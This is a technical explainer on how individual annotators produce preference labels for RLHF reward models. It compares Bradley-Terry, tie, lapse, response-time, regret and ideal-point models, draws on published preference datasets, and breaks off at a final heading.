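# How a single annotator chooses among preference options, and why it matters for feedback design

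## What is a model of an annotator, and why does training need one?

Developers train language models partly on human comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers to it, decides which answer is better, and ticks a grade on a form, such as "slightly better" or "about the same". Labels from an ordered set of grades are called ordinal feedback, and the simplest case is a plain choice between the two answers. Developers use thousands of these labels to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

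An annotator model is a rule or probability distribution that describes which grade a person ticks, given what that person thinks of the two answers. Someone who mildly prefers the first answer might tick "slightly better" every time, "better" on some days, or "about the same" because she saves the other grades for large differences. Engineers rarely write such a model down, but their training code contains one because it turns each grade into a number and treats that number as a measurement.

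### One comparison, from prompt to score

Suppose a user asks for a packing list for a week of summer hiking. Answer 1 is short and complete, while answer 2 is longer and includes a ski jacket. An annotator ticks "answer 1 is slightly better". The dataset stores the prompt, both answers and a label $Z$, which is 1 if the annotator chose answer 1 and 0 if they chose answer 2. A developer who wants to keep the strength of the preference can instead store a soft label, a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.75.

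The reward model usually starts life as a language model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, describes the common design: an extra output layer on top of the network turns its internal state at the last token of the answer into a single number. Call the two scores $r_1$ and $r_2$. The Bradley-Terry model converts their difference into a probability that answer 1 wins:

$$p = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

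Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three gives about 0.95. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Training compares $p$ with the label by means of the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -Z \log p - (1 - Z)\log(1 - p)$$

When $Z = 1$, only the first term remains, and the loss shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same expression for labels anywhere between 0 and 1.

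If five annotators label the hiking pair and four choose answer 1, the average label is 0.8. The loss is linear in $Z$, so its average over the five annotators is $-0.8 \log p - 0.2 \log(1-p)$. The slope of this average with respect to the score difference is $p - 0.8$, so the average loss falls until $p$ reaches 0.8 and rises afterwards. (It is 0.526 at $p = 0.7$, 0.500 at 0.8 and 0.545 at 0.9.) The best score difference is therefore $\log(0.8/0.2) = \log 4$, or about 1.39.

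This calculation depends only on the average label, 0.8, and not on how it arose. Four ticks worth 0.75 and one worth 1 also average 0.8, so they give the same 1.39. A real reward model is trained on few labels per pair and has to pool across similar pairs, but it is still fitted to the average label, whatever habits produced the labels.

Those habits can change the learned score difference a good deal. Suppose 95% of people prefer answer 1, which corresponds to a score difference of $\log 19$, about 2.94. If the annotators are cautious and all tick "slightly better" for the answer they prefer, with a label of 0.75 for answer 1 and 0.25 for answer 2, the average label drops to 0.725 and the learned difference to about 0.97. The reward model would then treat a near-unanimous preference as a fairly weak one.

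### Judgement, tick and share

Discussions of preference data often conflate three quantities. The annotator's judgement is how much better she privately finds answer 1. The grade is what she ticks. The preference share, $z$, is the proportion of the relevant population that prefers answer 1.

The strength of people's preferences doesn't determine $z$, the share of people who prefer answer 1. If a hundred people all find answer 1 slightly better, every preference is weak and $z$ is 1. If sixty of them strongly prefer answer 1 and forty strongly prefer answer 2, every preference is strong and $z$ is 0.6. An annotator who ticks "much better" in the second case is correctly reporting her own view, and she doesn't know what the other ninety-nine think.

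An annotator model describes how a person's judgement leads to the option they tick. Estimating the share of people who prefer one answer from those ticks requires a separate assumption about sampling. Liu and colleagues define this share, $z$, over the whole population that uses the language and treat each annotator as a random draw from it. If the form has two options and people tick the answer they prefer, the chance of a label of 1 is then exactly $z$. With more grades, Liu and colleagues need a further condition, marginal unbiasedness, under which the numerical labels for a pair still average to $z$.

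Annotators are not drawn at random. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, but required a relevant degree for the science questions and software engineering experience for the programming ones. These requirements are probably sensible if the aim is to catch wrong answers, but they also mean that the average label estimates the preferences of qualified people whom a labelling company could hire.

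The Bradley-Terry formula can describe either differences between people or randomness within one person. Liu and colleagues treat its probability as a share of the population. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but describes the score in it as the annotator's own hidden reward function, which puts the randomness within a person. A dataset with one label per pair cannot separate the two readings, because that would require asking the same person twice or asking many people about the same pair. Single labels seem to be the norm, though. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses a dataset with four labels per pair but keeps one at random for training to imitate typical practice.

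Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly describe RLHF as assuming that each person has a preference between the answers, that the labelling task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when people disagree. They complain that researchers have argued mostly about aggregation and taken for granted that annotators' choices express preferences at all.

### The scales in use

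In NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, annotators' grades become labels on a seven-level scale from −3 to 3, but no annotator sees seven levels. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) offered six grades ("slightly better", "better" and "much better", for either answer) plus an option to reject both answers as invalid. They left out a tie to stop annotators from avoiding a choice between the answers.

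The seventh level, 0, comes from averaging labels. Three to five people label each pair, and the team keeps the three labels closest together, averages them and rounds to the nearest whole number. If two people tick "slightly better" for answer 1 and one ticks it for answer 2, the result is 0. The recorded "equal" therefore describes a split among three people, none of whom called the answers equal. Before training, the team removed the 10% of tasks where even the three closest labels were more than two steps apart, then dropped the zeros, which made up 22% of the samples.

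The filtering makes the annotators appear to agree more than they did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the raw grades scored 0.489. Agreement rose to 0.843 after the team selected the three most similar labels and discarded the cases where annotators disagreed most, and to 0.878 without the zeros. Some of that rise comes from the selection itself, since picking the most similar labels will raise almost any measure of agreement.

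The written guidelines also affect what a label can mean. HelpSteer2's annotators were told to use "slightly better" only when the answers did not differ in correctness or in how well they followed instructions, and "much better" when one answer was correct and the other wrong. Annotators who saw no difference were told to prefer the shorter answer. Their label then reflects the length rule, and nothing in the dataset distinguishes it from a real, mild preference.

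Meta collected finer grades for Llama 3 but used little of the detail. Liu and colleagues report that annotators chose among four strengths ("significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "marginally better"), and that the team treated the top two as the same and discarded the pairs with the other two grades. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) confirms this and adds that the team removed a margin term, which in Llama 2 had pushed the scores further apart for stronger grades, because its benefit diminished as the data grew. This left the grades as a filter for which pairs entered training.

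Papers published in 2025 and 2026 follow much the same pattern, whether they collect new labels or reuse an existing dataset:

- Wang and colleagues kept the six grades and the averaging for HelpSteer3, with 40,476 samples. They publish the zeros but leave them out of reward-model training.
- MultiPref, the dataset with four labels per pair, distinguishes clear from slight preferences and allows ties. Ties are 26% of its labels after a filter for length, and *ResponseRank* ignores them in both training and evaluation.
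- *MER 2026* (2026), a challenge about descriptions of emotion in videos, offered a three-way choice with a tie. Its organisers kept the 380 of 1,000 test samples on which annotators reached consensus, then removed ties as ambiguous, which left 379.
- *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) has annotators select a preferred answer and puts its effort into numbers of people instead, with 2,582 prompts that at least ten annotators each labelled. Even ten independent labels would fix a share of 0.8 only to within a standard error of about 0.13.

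*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offers some evidence for discarding the weak grades. Its 87 participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries on a five-grade scale that included "about the same". Ten of them returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons. They favoured the same answer again in 34 of the 46 cases they had first graded "much better" (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 they had graded "slightly better" (58.6%). The paper then built its reward model on the "much better" pairs alone, 291 of 821 usable judgements. With so few repeats, the gap could be chance, and 58.6% is compatible with a weak but real signal that a larger dataset could recover by averaging out the noise.

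### Why the missing model matters

Developers who keep the strengths can use them to add a margin, as in Llama 2, to set soft labels, or to weight the loss, as Wang and colleagues did for HelpSteer2 by multiplying it by 1, 2 or 3. When training started from the same base model, the weighted loss scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, while the plain loss and the margin both scored 91.5. So the strengths seem to contain useful information, at least for one method on one benchmark.

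The choice among these options matters more than it appears to. Suppose four people tick "slightly better" for answer 1, one person ticks "much better" for answer 2, and the dataset keeps all five labels.

| Treatment of the five ticks | Best $p$ for answer 1 | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 4/5 = 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Soft labels (0.75 for "slightly", 0 for the dissenter) | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.41 |
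| Loss weighted by strength (1 and 3) | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Strong grades only | 0 | negative, with no lower limit |

The last row applies Llama 3's rule to this invented case. The rule keeps only the dissenter's label, so training favors answer 2. Which row is right depends on what the four mild ticks mean. If they come from people with a small but definite preference, and the goal is to learn what share of the population prefers each answer, then direction alone gives the best estimate. If they come from people who saw no difference and picked the shorter answer, the dissenter may be the only one with a preference. We cannot tell which is true from the ticks without a view of how people produce them, and that view is an annotator model. Afsharrad and colleagues' main objection to margins, weights and soft labels is that each changes the loss by hand, without a mathematical account of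 how people assign grades.

The HelpSteer data show how hard it is to tell a preference from a habit once the labels have been collected. In the general, science and programming parts of HelpSteer3, the combined labels peak near −2 and 2, while in the multilingual part they peak near 0, as they did in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The labelling company Scale AI, which handled the first three parts, may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements than the annotators at Translated, which handled the multilingual part. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, since they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of user conversations, and answers to easy prompts may differ less.

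Neither explanation fully fits the data. Scale AI labelled both HelpSteer2 and the programming part of HelpSteer3, using ShareGPT prompts each time, yet the HelpSteer2 labels cluster at 0 and the HelpSteer3 programming labels peak at 2 in either direction. Something else must have changed, perhaps the annotators' instructions or the answers themselves. If the answers changed, the extra grades recorded a real difference in quality that a two-option form would have missed. If the instructions changed, the reward model learned larger score gaps because people filled in the form differently.

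## How does one annotator choose between two answers?

A form with two options is the easiest case to model because the annotator doesn't have to interpret labels like "slightly better". But the same person, shown the same two answers on different days, will sometimes choose differently, and an annotator model has to specify how often and why. Most reward-model training relies on random utility, an old idea from psychology and economics in which a person compares two values after random noise has been added to each.

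### Value plus noise

Suppose answers 1 and 2 have fixed values $u_1$ and $u_2$ to the annotator. Each time she looks at the pair, her impression of each answer differs from its value by a random amount, $\varepsilon_1$ or $\varepsilon_2$. She picks answer 1 if $u_1 + \varepsilon_1 > u_2 + \varepsilon_2$. With the hiking list, she might notice the ski jacket on Monday and skim past it on Tuesday, even though her opinion of ski jackets hasn't changed.

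How often she picks answer 1 depends on the distribution of the noise. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use the standard choice, Gumbel noise, which falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x/\tau})$. The noise scale $\tau$ is positive, and the larger it is, the more her impressions tend to differ from her values.

The Bradley-Terry model follows in two steps. First, replace each total $U = u + \varepsilon$ by $W = e^{-U/\tau}$. A higher total gives a smaller $W$, so she picks the answer with the smaller $W$. Under Gumbel noise, $W$ has an exponential distribution with rate $q = e^{u/\tau}$, which also describes the waiting time until a radioactive atom decays. Second, ask which of two such waiting times ends first:

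$$P(\text{answer 1}) = \int_0^\infty q_1 e^{-q_1 t}\, e^{-q_2 t}\, dt = \frac{q_1}{q_1 + q_2} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u_1 - u_2}{\tau}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with each answer's score equal to its value divided by the noise scale.

The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 without adding noise, by assuming that people choose each option with a probability proportional to its strength. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) connect the Bradley-Terry model to this rule, with the reward as the logarithm of the strength. They also criticize the early RLHF papers for using a model best known for ranking sports teams without explaining what makes an annotator's choice random.

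Louis Thurstone had proposed normal noise in 1927. If each impression has an independent normal error with standard deviation $s$, the difference between the two errors has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$, and

$$P(\text{answer 1}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_1 - u_2}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two models are hard to tell apart. Suppose we set both so that some gap in value produces an 80% choice. Doubling the gap gives 94.1% under Gumbel noise and 95.4% under normal noise, and tripling it gives 98.5% and 99.4%. Separating 94.1% from 95.4% on a single pair would take more than a thousand independent judgements, so convenience is a reasonable ground for choosing the logistic version.

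### What the noise scale means for one person

The noise scale $\tau$ has the same units as value. If the gap in value between two answers is 1.39 and $\tau$ is 1, the annotator picks the answer she values more 80% of the time. With $\tau = 0.5$ she picks it 94% of the time, and with $\tau = 2$ only 67%. The probability approaches 100% as $\tau$ approaches zero and 50% as $\tau$ grows.

Choices reveal only the ratio of the gap to $\tau$, so a distracted person with a strong preference and a careful person with a mild one can produce identical labels. Dong and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1 for simplicity. This only fixes the unit of measurement when there is one annotator, but for a team it assumes that everyone is equally consistent. Suppose two annotators both value answer 1 two points more than answer 2, but one has $\tau = 1$ and the other $\tau = 4$. They choose it 88% and 62% of the time,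 which averages to 75%, so a reward model trained on their labels learns a gap of 1.11 instead of 2.

The noise may also differ between pairs. Two long proofs are harder to compare than two packing lists. If the annotator's impressions are noisier for the proofs, the reward model will learn a small difference in reward between a correct proof and a flawed one because proofs are hard to check, even if she cares a great deal about correctness.

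### Noise or disagreement

If 80% of labels for a pair favour answer 1, everyone may mildly prefer answer 1 but choose answer 2 one time in five. Or one person in five may always choose answer 2, with everyone else always choosing answer 1. Collecting only one label per person can't distinguish these cases.

Asking more people once each doesn't help with this pair either. Two different annotators agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$ whichever story is true. The stories differ when the same person sees the pair again. If everyone flips one time in five, she agrees with herself 68% of the time, and if nobody flips, she always does. (This assumes that she doesn't simply remember her first tick.)

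Mixed cases fall in between. Let $p_i$ be the chance that annotator $i$ picks answer 1, and $\bar p$ the average of these chances. The expected rate of self-agreement is

$$1 - 2\bar p(1-\bar p) + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

The variance is zero when all annotators have the same chance of picking answer 1. When $\bar p = 0.8$, it reaches 0.16 if every annotator is certain, and a measured self-agreement of 84% would put it halfway between these values. Without repeated judgments of the same pair, the next best evidence is a pattern across pairs. If the people who prefer the longer packing list also prefer longer answers elsewhere, their dissent probably isn't noise.

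The small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that individual annotators' choices are quite noisy, since participants favoured the same answer again in only 68% of the repeats. Pure noise would produce the same figure on a pair where the annotator picks one answer 80% of the time, but the test covered many pairs, and possibly none had that split. Some of the changed labels may also have been changes to a tie rather than to the other answer.

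Reward-model datasets rarely contain the repeated comparisons that would settle this. Sun and colleagues contrast these datasets with the public chatbot arena, where users compare language models with each other. The arena had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model. An individual answer in a reward-model dataset typically appears in one comparison.

The distinction matters because a reward model can represent noise but not every kind of disagreement. If all annotators share the same values and differ only by Gumbel noise, the log-odds of their choices are differences between scores, so they sum to zero around any loop of three answers. Suppose instead that there are three equal groups with no noise. One ranks the answers A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but averaging them produces a cycle in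 which two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Dong and colleagues use the same shares in an example and note that the log-odds sum to $3 \log 2$ around the loop, so no set of scores can fit all three comparisons.

### Careless ticks

Some ticks involve no comparison at all. An annotator at the end of a long shift may click at random, and her chance of doing so has nothing to do with how close the answers are. Researchers who study perception handle such responses with a lapse rate, $\ell$, the fraction of looks on which a person effectively flips a coin:

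$$P(\text{answer 1}) = \frac{\ell}{2} + (1-\ell)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{u_1-u_2}{\tau}\right)$$

An annotator with a lapse rate of 10% picks even a vastly better answer only 95% of the time, because she chooses at random when she lapses. Ordinary noise causes fewer errors as the difference in quality between the answers grows, but lapses remain just as frequent. We can therefore use check questions with an obvious right answer to measure the lapse rate $\ell$, but we learn little from them about the noise level $\tau$.

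The plain Bradley-Terry loss has no lapse term, so a reward model trained with it fits careless ticks by shrinking the gaps between rewards. At a 10% lapse rate and $\tau = 1$, the model learns a true gap of 1 as 0.89, a gap of 4 as 2.65 and a gap of 6 as 2.90, and the learned gap can never exceed 2.94. Small gaps change little, but strong preferences become hard to distinguish from one another.

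This compression is harmless when a developer samples several answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, because only the order of the scores matters. Sun and colleagues would say that it is harmless in general, since they argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right. They assume only that an annotator's chance of picking the better answer rises with the gap, which is still true with a fixed lapse rate. Their argument is less convincing when the developer uses reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Liu and colleagues explain that the best policy under that penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 4 multiplies the odds of the better answer by 55 and a gap of 2.65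 multiplies them by 14, so the resulting language model behaves differently even though the order of the answers is the same.

### Ties

Random utility with continuous noise never produces an exact tie, so a form with "about the same" needs an extra assumption. The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, supposes that the annotator ticks a tie whenever the noisy difference between the answers falls within a distance $c$ of zero. With scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ and $\lambda = e^c$, the probabilities are

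$$P(\text{answer 1}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + \lambda e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2 - c)$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\lambda^2 - 1)\,e^{r_1} e^{r_2}}{(e^{r_1} + \lambda e^{r_2})(\lambda e^{r_1} + e^{r_2})}$$

When $\lambda = 1$, there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. A tie is most likely when the two answers are equally good, and its probability is then $(\lambda - 1)/(\lambda + 1)$. If all MultiPref annotators shared one $\lambda$, it would have to be at least 1.70 to produce the 26% of ties in the data.

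Roger Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970. He gave the tie a strength of its own, proportional to the geometric mean of the two answers' strengths:

$$P(\text{answer 1}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{D}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\, e^{(r_1+r_2)/2}}{D}, \qquad D = e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + \nu\, e^{(r_1+r_2)/2}$$

Here $\nu$ controls how common ties are. Among the ticks that aren't ties, the odds of the first answer over the second are still $e^{r_1 - r_2}$, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

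Whether a developer can safely throw ties away depends on this difference. Suppose two answers have a true gap of 1.39, so that an annotator would choose the better one 80% of the time on a two-option form. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\nu = 1$, both models predict a tie one time in three for equal answers.

| | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Ticks answer 1 | 67% | 57% |
| Ticks a tie | 22% | 29% |
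| Ticks answer 2 | 11% | 14% |
| Gap learned if ties are dropped | 1.79 | 1.39 |
| Gap learned if a tie counts as 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.92 |

Dropping ties gives the correct gap between the two answers under Davidson's model but exaggerates it under Rao and Kupper's. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer shrinks the gap under both models.

The bottom row also shows how marginal unbiasedness can fail. If the preference share is the 80% from the two-option form, marginal unbiasedness requires the labels to still average 0.8 when the form includes a tie option. They average 0.78 under the Rao-Kupper model and 0.71 under Davidson's. Neither model is unusual, so marginal unbiasedness is a substantive assumption about how people use the tie option.

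Liu and colleagues reject the Rao-Kupper model for reward modelling. Predicting draws is useful in football, they argue, but a reward model only has to capture the general direction of people's preferences, and $\lambda$ is one more setting to tune. They add that a five-grade form would require three such settings. (If the form treats the two answers symmetrically, two cut-points should be enough.)

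The developer uses the tie model to interpret the labels during training, and can then discard it and keep the scores. As the table shows, those scores depend on the interpretation, so the tie model matters even though they are right that nobody needs a reward model to forecast ties. A developer who avoids $\lambda$ by counting ties as 0.5 is still making an assumption about annotators, but has no parameter with which to check it.

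### How long the choice takes

So far each look at a pair has been instantaneous. Psychologists who study response times use evidence-accumulation models, in which the noise builds up while the annotator deliberates. In the most common one, the drift-diffusion model, a running total starts at zero and drifts at an average rate $v$, which is positive if she prefers answer 1 and negative if she prefers answer 2. Random jolts also push the total up and down. She chooses answer 1 when the total reaches $+a$ and answer 2 when it reaches $-a$.

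Both the choice and its timing follow from simple averages. Call the running total $E$, let the jolts have unit variance per unit of time, and let $P$ be the chance of stopping at $+a$. The average of $e^{-2vE}$ stays at its starting value of 1 throughout, so at the moment of choice

$$P e^{-2av} + (1-P)e^{2av} = 1, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}}$$

The average total at that moment is $a(2P - 1) = a\tanh(av)$. It must also equal the drift multiplied by the mean decision time $T$, so

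$$T = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

or $a^2$ when $v = 0$.

If the drift equals the difference in value, the choice formula is again Bradley-Terry, with a noise scale of $1/(2a)$. Noise therefore depends partly on how cautious the person is. Someone who demands more evidence chooses more consistently but takes longer.

Timing adds the most where choices have become predictable. With $a = 1$:

| Drift $v$ | Chance of choosing the preferred answer | Mean decision time |
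|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

When the drift rises from 2 to 4, the choices barely change but the decision time halves. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. Every skip is the same choice, but a quick skip suggests stronger dislike than a slow one.

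They study a bandit problem, in which a system must find the option a person likes best by choosing which pairs to show them in a limited time. They code each choice as $+1$ or $-1$ and divide the average choice by the average decision time, which gives $v/a$ by the two formulas above. In simulations based on three real-world datasets, the system picked the wrong option much less often when it used response times as well as choices. The gain came from pairs with strong preferences, while on close pairs the times added little but did no harm.

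The method averages over repeated showings of the same pair, but reward-model datasets seldom repeat pairs. It also assumes that a person's preferences are a linear function of an option's features, and that she spends a constant, known amount of time taking in each pair before she starts to decide. Li and colleagues found, however, that not knowing this constant made a negligible difference.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) adapts the idea to existing data, with reward models that can be neural networks. With $a = 1$, the reward gap equals the average choice divided by the average decision time. When the data has only one choice per pair, the average time has to come from a second fitted model, and errors in that model make the estimated gap wrong. If the fitted time is 20% too high, the gap comes out 17% too low.

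Their remedy starts with a rough estimate of the gap, which ordinary Bradley-Terry training can supply. They adjust each label by that estimate times the difference between the observed and predicted time. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the two mistakes. In the same example, if the first estimate of the gap is 10% too low, the final one is less than 2% off. In theory, the method should also save a lot of data when preferences are strong, and in synthetic and image-preference experiments it beat training on choices alone.

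Images are a favourable case because people take them in quickly. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that with language, the time before deliberation may depend on the text. An annotator who spends two minutes on a pair of essays has probably spent most of that time reading. Sawarni and colleagues also assume that everyone has the same reward function, which removes disagreement between annotators from the problem.

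### Response times on real preference labels

*ResponseRank* relies on a weaker assumption. It uses response times only to rank comparisons, and only within groups where the times should be comparable, such as one annotator's labels. A slow reader's times are then never compared with a fast reader's. If an annotator took 1.2 seconds over one pair and 2.3 over another, the method pushes the reward model towards a larger gap for the first pair, without specifying how much larger.

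For two comparisons, let $s_1$ be the predicted gap in favour of the chosen answer in the quick one and $s_2$ the gap in the slow one. Training maximises

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}$$

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which keeps both real gaps positive. If a group contains one comparison, only one factor remains, the Bradley-Terry probability.

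The method worked on simulated annotators. The researchers generated small datasets of 50 training comparisons, with choices and times from three different processes, and gave each group its own speed. The method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. When a drift-diffusion process generated the data, the method predicted 77.7% of held-out choices correctly, against 76.3% for Bradley-Terry. A method that fitted the raw times directly predicted only 71.4% correctly, because it treated differences in speed between groups as differences in preference.

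Real response times were a failure. The researchers trained reward models on MultiPref, whose records include how long each annotation took, and grouped the labels by annotator and by length of text. They also tried other indications of strength, and random rankings as a control. These are the average scores over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark used for HelpSteer2:

| Source of the strength ranking | Score |
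|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Annotator's own "clear" or "slight" | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |

Response times did no better than random numbers. They reached 72.4% on held-out MultiPref labels, compared with 70.9% for Bradley-Terry, but random rankings reached 72.2%, so nearly all of the gain came from the training method. The annotators' own grades improved slightly on Bradley-Terry, but the difference could easily be chance.

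The way time was recorded is a likely cause. MultiPref's annotators also rated helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and gave reasons for their choices, and the recorded time covers all of this. For a typical annotator, time had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the text but only −0.08 with agreement among annotators, which the researchers used as a proxy for preference strength. Controlling for length as well weakened the correlation with agreement to −0.05. Lapses in attention may also have contributed, because careless choices are usually quick, and a method that treats speed as a sign of strong preference gives them extra weight.

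Using agreement among four people as a stand-in for preference strength makes the correlation harder to interpret, because agreement is closer to the preference share than to the strength of one person's preference. If annotators hold firm but opposing views, each may decide quickly on the pairs where the group is split. Response times could then be a good measure of individual strength and still show no correlation with agreement. The −0.08 is therefore weak evidence against the drift-diffusion account, though this doesn't change the benchmark score. A fairer test would show short answers, offer two options and stop timing at the click.

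### When people judge behaviour that unfolds over time

All these models assume that the annotator compares the value of what she sees. For a clip of a robot or a game, that value could mean two things. Researchers in reinforcement learning from preferences usually assume that people add up the reward earned during each clip and compare the sums. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, Bradley Knox and colleagues (2022) proposed that people instead compare regret, meaning how far each clip falls short of the best available behaviour.

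Imagine a delivery robot that loses one point per step and starts ten steps from its destination. In one clip it takes three steps towards the destination, and in the other three steps away. Both clips earn −3, so the summed-reward model predicts a coin flip. To calculate regret, take the best total available from the start of a clip and subtract both the reward earned during the clip and the best total available from its end:

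$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \Big[\sum r + V^*(\text{end})\Big]$$

The regret is $-10 - (-3 - 7) = 0$ for the first clip and $-10 - (-3 - 13) = 6$ for the second. Putting the difference into the logistic function, with a noise scale of 1, gives a 99.8% chance of preferring the first clip, which seems much closer to what a person would do.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people who had learned the rules and scoring of a grid-based delivery game and then compared short clips of it. The regret model predicted their choices better, and the rewards learned with it produced behaviour that fitted the game's goals better. These participants were well placed to recognise a wasted move because they knew the scoring, but people judging an unfamiliar task may not know what the best behaviour would have been.

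The two models make the same predictions when annotators compare complete answers to a single prompt. Both answers start from that prompt and nothing follows them, so $V^*(\text{start})$ cancels and the difference in regret is just the difference in reward. The predictions differ when annotators compare unfinished work, such as the first half of a conversation or the opening steps of a coding agent. An annotator may prefer an agent that begins by reading the documentation because of what that step leads to, but a reward model trained on the assumption of summed reward would assign reward to the reading itself.

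## Does an annotator choose the answer closest to an ideal?

Random utility takes the value of each answer as given. In 1950 the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed a model of where such values come from: a person has an ideal in mind and prefers whichever option lies nearer to it. For a language model's answers, the ideal might be a certain length, level of detail or degree of formality. (The closest-grade rule is a different idea, about how an annotator fills in the form. Coombs's model is about which answer she likes.)

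### Folding the line

If we place the answers on a line by length and fold it at the annotator's ideal, say 200 words, the shorter answers lie on top of the longer ones, and moving away from the fold gives her order of preference. Answers of 50, 100 and 400 words are 150, 100 and 200 words from her ideal, so she ranks the 100-word answer first, the 50-word answer second and the 400-word answer last. A researcher who has only the rankings must unfold them to recover the line and each person's place on it, which is why this is called the "unfolding model".

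The model rules out some rankings. An annotator who judges answers only by how close they are to an ideal length can't rank the middle of three lengths last, so only four of the six possible orders can occur. With four answers, at most seven of the 24 orders can occur.

Actual choices are noisy. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, a framework for learning from people who want different things, let the probability of a choice depend on the difference in squared distances. With a logistic curve, an ideal $a$ and answers at $x_1$ and $x_2$,

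$$P(\text{answer 1}) = \sigma\big((x_2 - a)^2 - (x_1 - a)^2\big)$$

For the annotator whose ideal is 200 words, the squared distance, measured in hundreds of words, is 2.25 for a 50-word answer and 4 for a 400-word answer. The difference is 1.75, so she picks the short answer 85% of the time. Someone whose ideal is 225 words, halfway between the two, would choose each answer half the time even though the answers are very different.

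Squaring the distance is convenient but not always plausible. It implies that our annotator chooses a 200-word answer over a 300-word one only 73% of the time, yet is practically certain to choose 900 words over 1,000, because the squared distances are 49 and 64. I expect most people to be less consistent in the second choice than in the first, because they can hardly tell two far-too-long answers apart.

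### One ideal or several

For a single annotator, minus the squared distance between an answer and her ideal is a reward function like any other. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in the conference version of *PAL* that the ideal-point model with a logistic curve is the Bradley-Terry model with a score based on distance. A flexible reward model can therefore learn her preferences from ordinary labels, without mention of an ideal.

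A score that is linear in length can't represent a preference for an ideal length, because it either always rises or always falls as answers get longer. Adding squared length as a feature fixes this. If $x$ is an answer's length and $a$ is the ideal, then $-(x-a)^2 = -x^2 + 2ax - a^2$, which is linear in $x$ and $x^2$ apart from a constant that cancels when two answers are compared. A large reward model can probably learn such features during training, so the problem is more likely in small models fitted to a fixed set of features.

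Pooling people with different ideals is harder to fix. Suppose one annotator wants 200-word answers and another wants 400-word answers. When they compare answers of those two lengths, each chooses their own ideal about 98% of the time, so their pooled labels split evenly. If we add a 300-word answer, it beats either of the others 61% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels would score the 300-word answer highest. Neither annotator likes that length best, but it may be a decent compromise.

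If three annotators want 200 words and one wants 400, the 200-word answer beats the 400-word one 74% of the time. The reward model then favours the majority's length for everybody, which *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes as a systematic bias of single reward models. The pooled labels also no longer fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Under that formula, the log-odds for 200 words over 300 (0.24) and for 300 over 400 (1.28) should add up to 1.52 for 200 over 400, but the actual figure is 1.05.

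Without noise, majority preferences never form a cycle when people differ only in where their ideal falls on a single line. In the earlier example, the answers A, B and C each came last for one group. That can't happen on a line, because the answer in the middle is never the farthest from anyone's ideal. Cycles become possible when people care about two qualities, such as length and formality.

Dong and colleagues found a related pattern in people's ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi. As they described the items to the reward model in more detail, it lost less accuracy from confusing different items but more from contradictions among the pooled preferences. The model often lost the least accuracy overall at an intermediate level of detail.

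### Ideal points fitted to preference data

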